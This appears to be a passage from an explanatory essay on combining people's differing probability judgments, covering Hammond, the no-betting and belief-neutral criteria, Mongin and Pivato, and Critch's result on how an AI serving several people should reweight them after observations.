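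Alice and Bob can bet together on a card drawn from a pack with one joker. They give a red card a probability of 0.49, a black card 0.49 and the joker 0.02. Alice then secretly learns that the card isn't black, and Bob that it isn't red. Each now gives the joker a probability of about 0.04 and would rather bet against it. They agree about the probability and the bet, and any weighted average of their probabilities also gives the joker 0.04. But what they know together rules out every card except the joker. Mongin and Pivato call this "complementary ignorance", since each lacks what the other knows.

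Hammond once recommended multiplying people's probabilities together, with suitable weights as exponents, instead of averaging them. Under this rule, combining opinions and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then combining. The rule also correctly identifies the card as the joker, because Alice gives black a probability of zero and Bob gives red a probability of zero. But anyone who is wrongly certain that something is impossible can impose that mistake on everyone else.

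Two proposals from 2014 avoid choosing a single probability for society. Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler's "no-betting" criterion accepts a unanimous preference only if some single probability function would make the option better for everyone. The bridge is better for the islanders only if the probability that most traffic flows to the mainland is above 0.6, and better for the mainlanders only if it is below 0.4. No probability satisfies both conditions, so the bridge does not meet the criterion.

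Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a "belief-neutral" criterion, which compares options under every weighted average of the people's own beliefs. If one option is worse under all of them, the planner can reject it without deciding who is right. The bridge always loses 1 in total, so it fails this test too. If the islanders stood to gain 4 instead of 2, the bridge would produce a total gain of 0.6 by the islanders' probabilities and a total loss of 0.6 by the mainlanders', so the belief-neutral criterion would neither accept nor reject it. The bridge would still fail the no-betting test, because the islanders would gain only at a probability above 0.43 and the mainlanders only at one below 0.4.

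Later proposals mostly vary these conditions. Shiri Alon and Gabrielle Gayer would have society prefer one option to another if it is better for every person according to every person's probabilities. The bridge fails this condition too, since by the islanders' probabilities the mainlanders lose 2 on average. But Alice and Bob's bet passes, so the condition doesn't solve the problem of complementary ignorance.

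Mongin and Pivato's own proposal separates matters on which everyone shares the same probabilities, such as a coin toss, from matters on which they differ. Society respects unanimous preferences about the first kind. For the second, it forms its own probabilities, which need not be connected to anyone's opinion. This avoids forcing a wrong answer about the joker, but the planner still has to find out what Alice and Bob know to get the right one.

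### An AI that serves people with different beliefs

The same conflict affects an AI that works for several people. If they share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's results suggest that the AI should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that when people's beliefs differ, the AI has to give more weight over time to those whose beliefs better predict its observations. Otherwise, some other plan would look better to everyone at the start.

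The reason is that each person evaluates the plan by their own probabilities. A plan that no alternative beats in everyone's eyes maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. After the AI makes an observation o, its remaining choices should maximise

Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(o) × (person i's expected utility given o),

where the sum runs over the people and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gave to the observation in advance. Each person's weight has been multiplied by how strongly they expected what happened.

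Suppose an AI manages the bridge for both sides and weights them equally at first, and the traffic flows to the mainland. The islanders gave this a probability of 0.8 and the mainlanders 0.2, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If both sides treat each year's traffic as independent, three years of traffic to the mainland make the islanders' weight 64 times the mainlanders'.

Both sides would accept this in advance. If the AI will have £100 to share out after the first year, it could promise each side £50. Or it could promise £80 to the side whose prediction comes true and £20 to the other. By its own probabilities, each side expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = £68 from the second arrangement, so both prefer it. (If utility is the logarithm of money, 80 to 20 is exactly the split that Critch's formula gives.)

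But this is a bet, like the duel. The total is £100 either way, and no single probability makes both sides expect more than £50. The arrangement therefore fails the no-betting test, although everyone agreed to it. After three years the AI would almost ignore the mainlanders, even though their needs haven't changed and their only mistake was about traffic.

An ex post planner would keep the weights equal and use one set of probabilities for both sides. It would go on protecting the mainlanders' interests no matter how badly they had predicted. But at the start, both sides would have chosen the AI that lets them bet over this planner.
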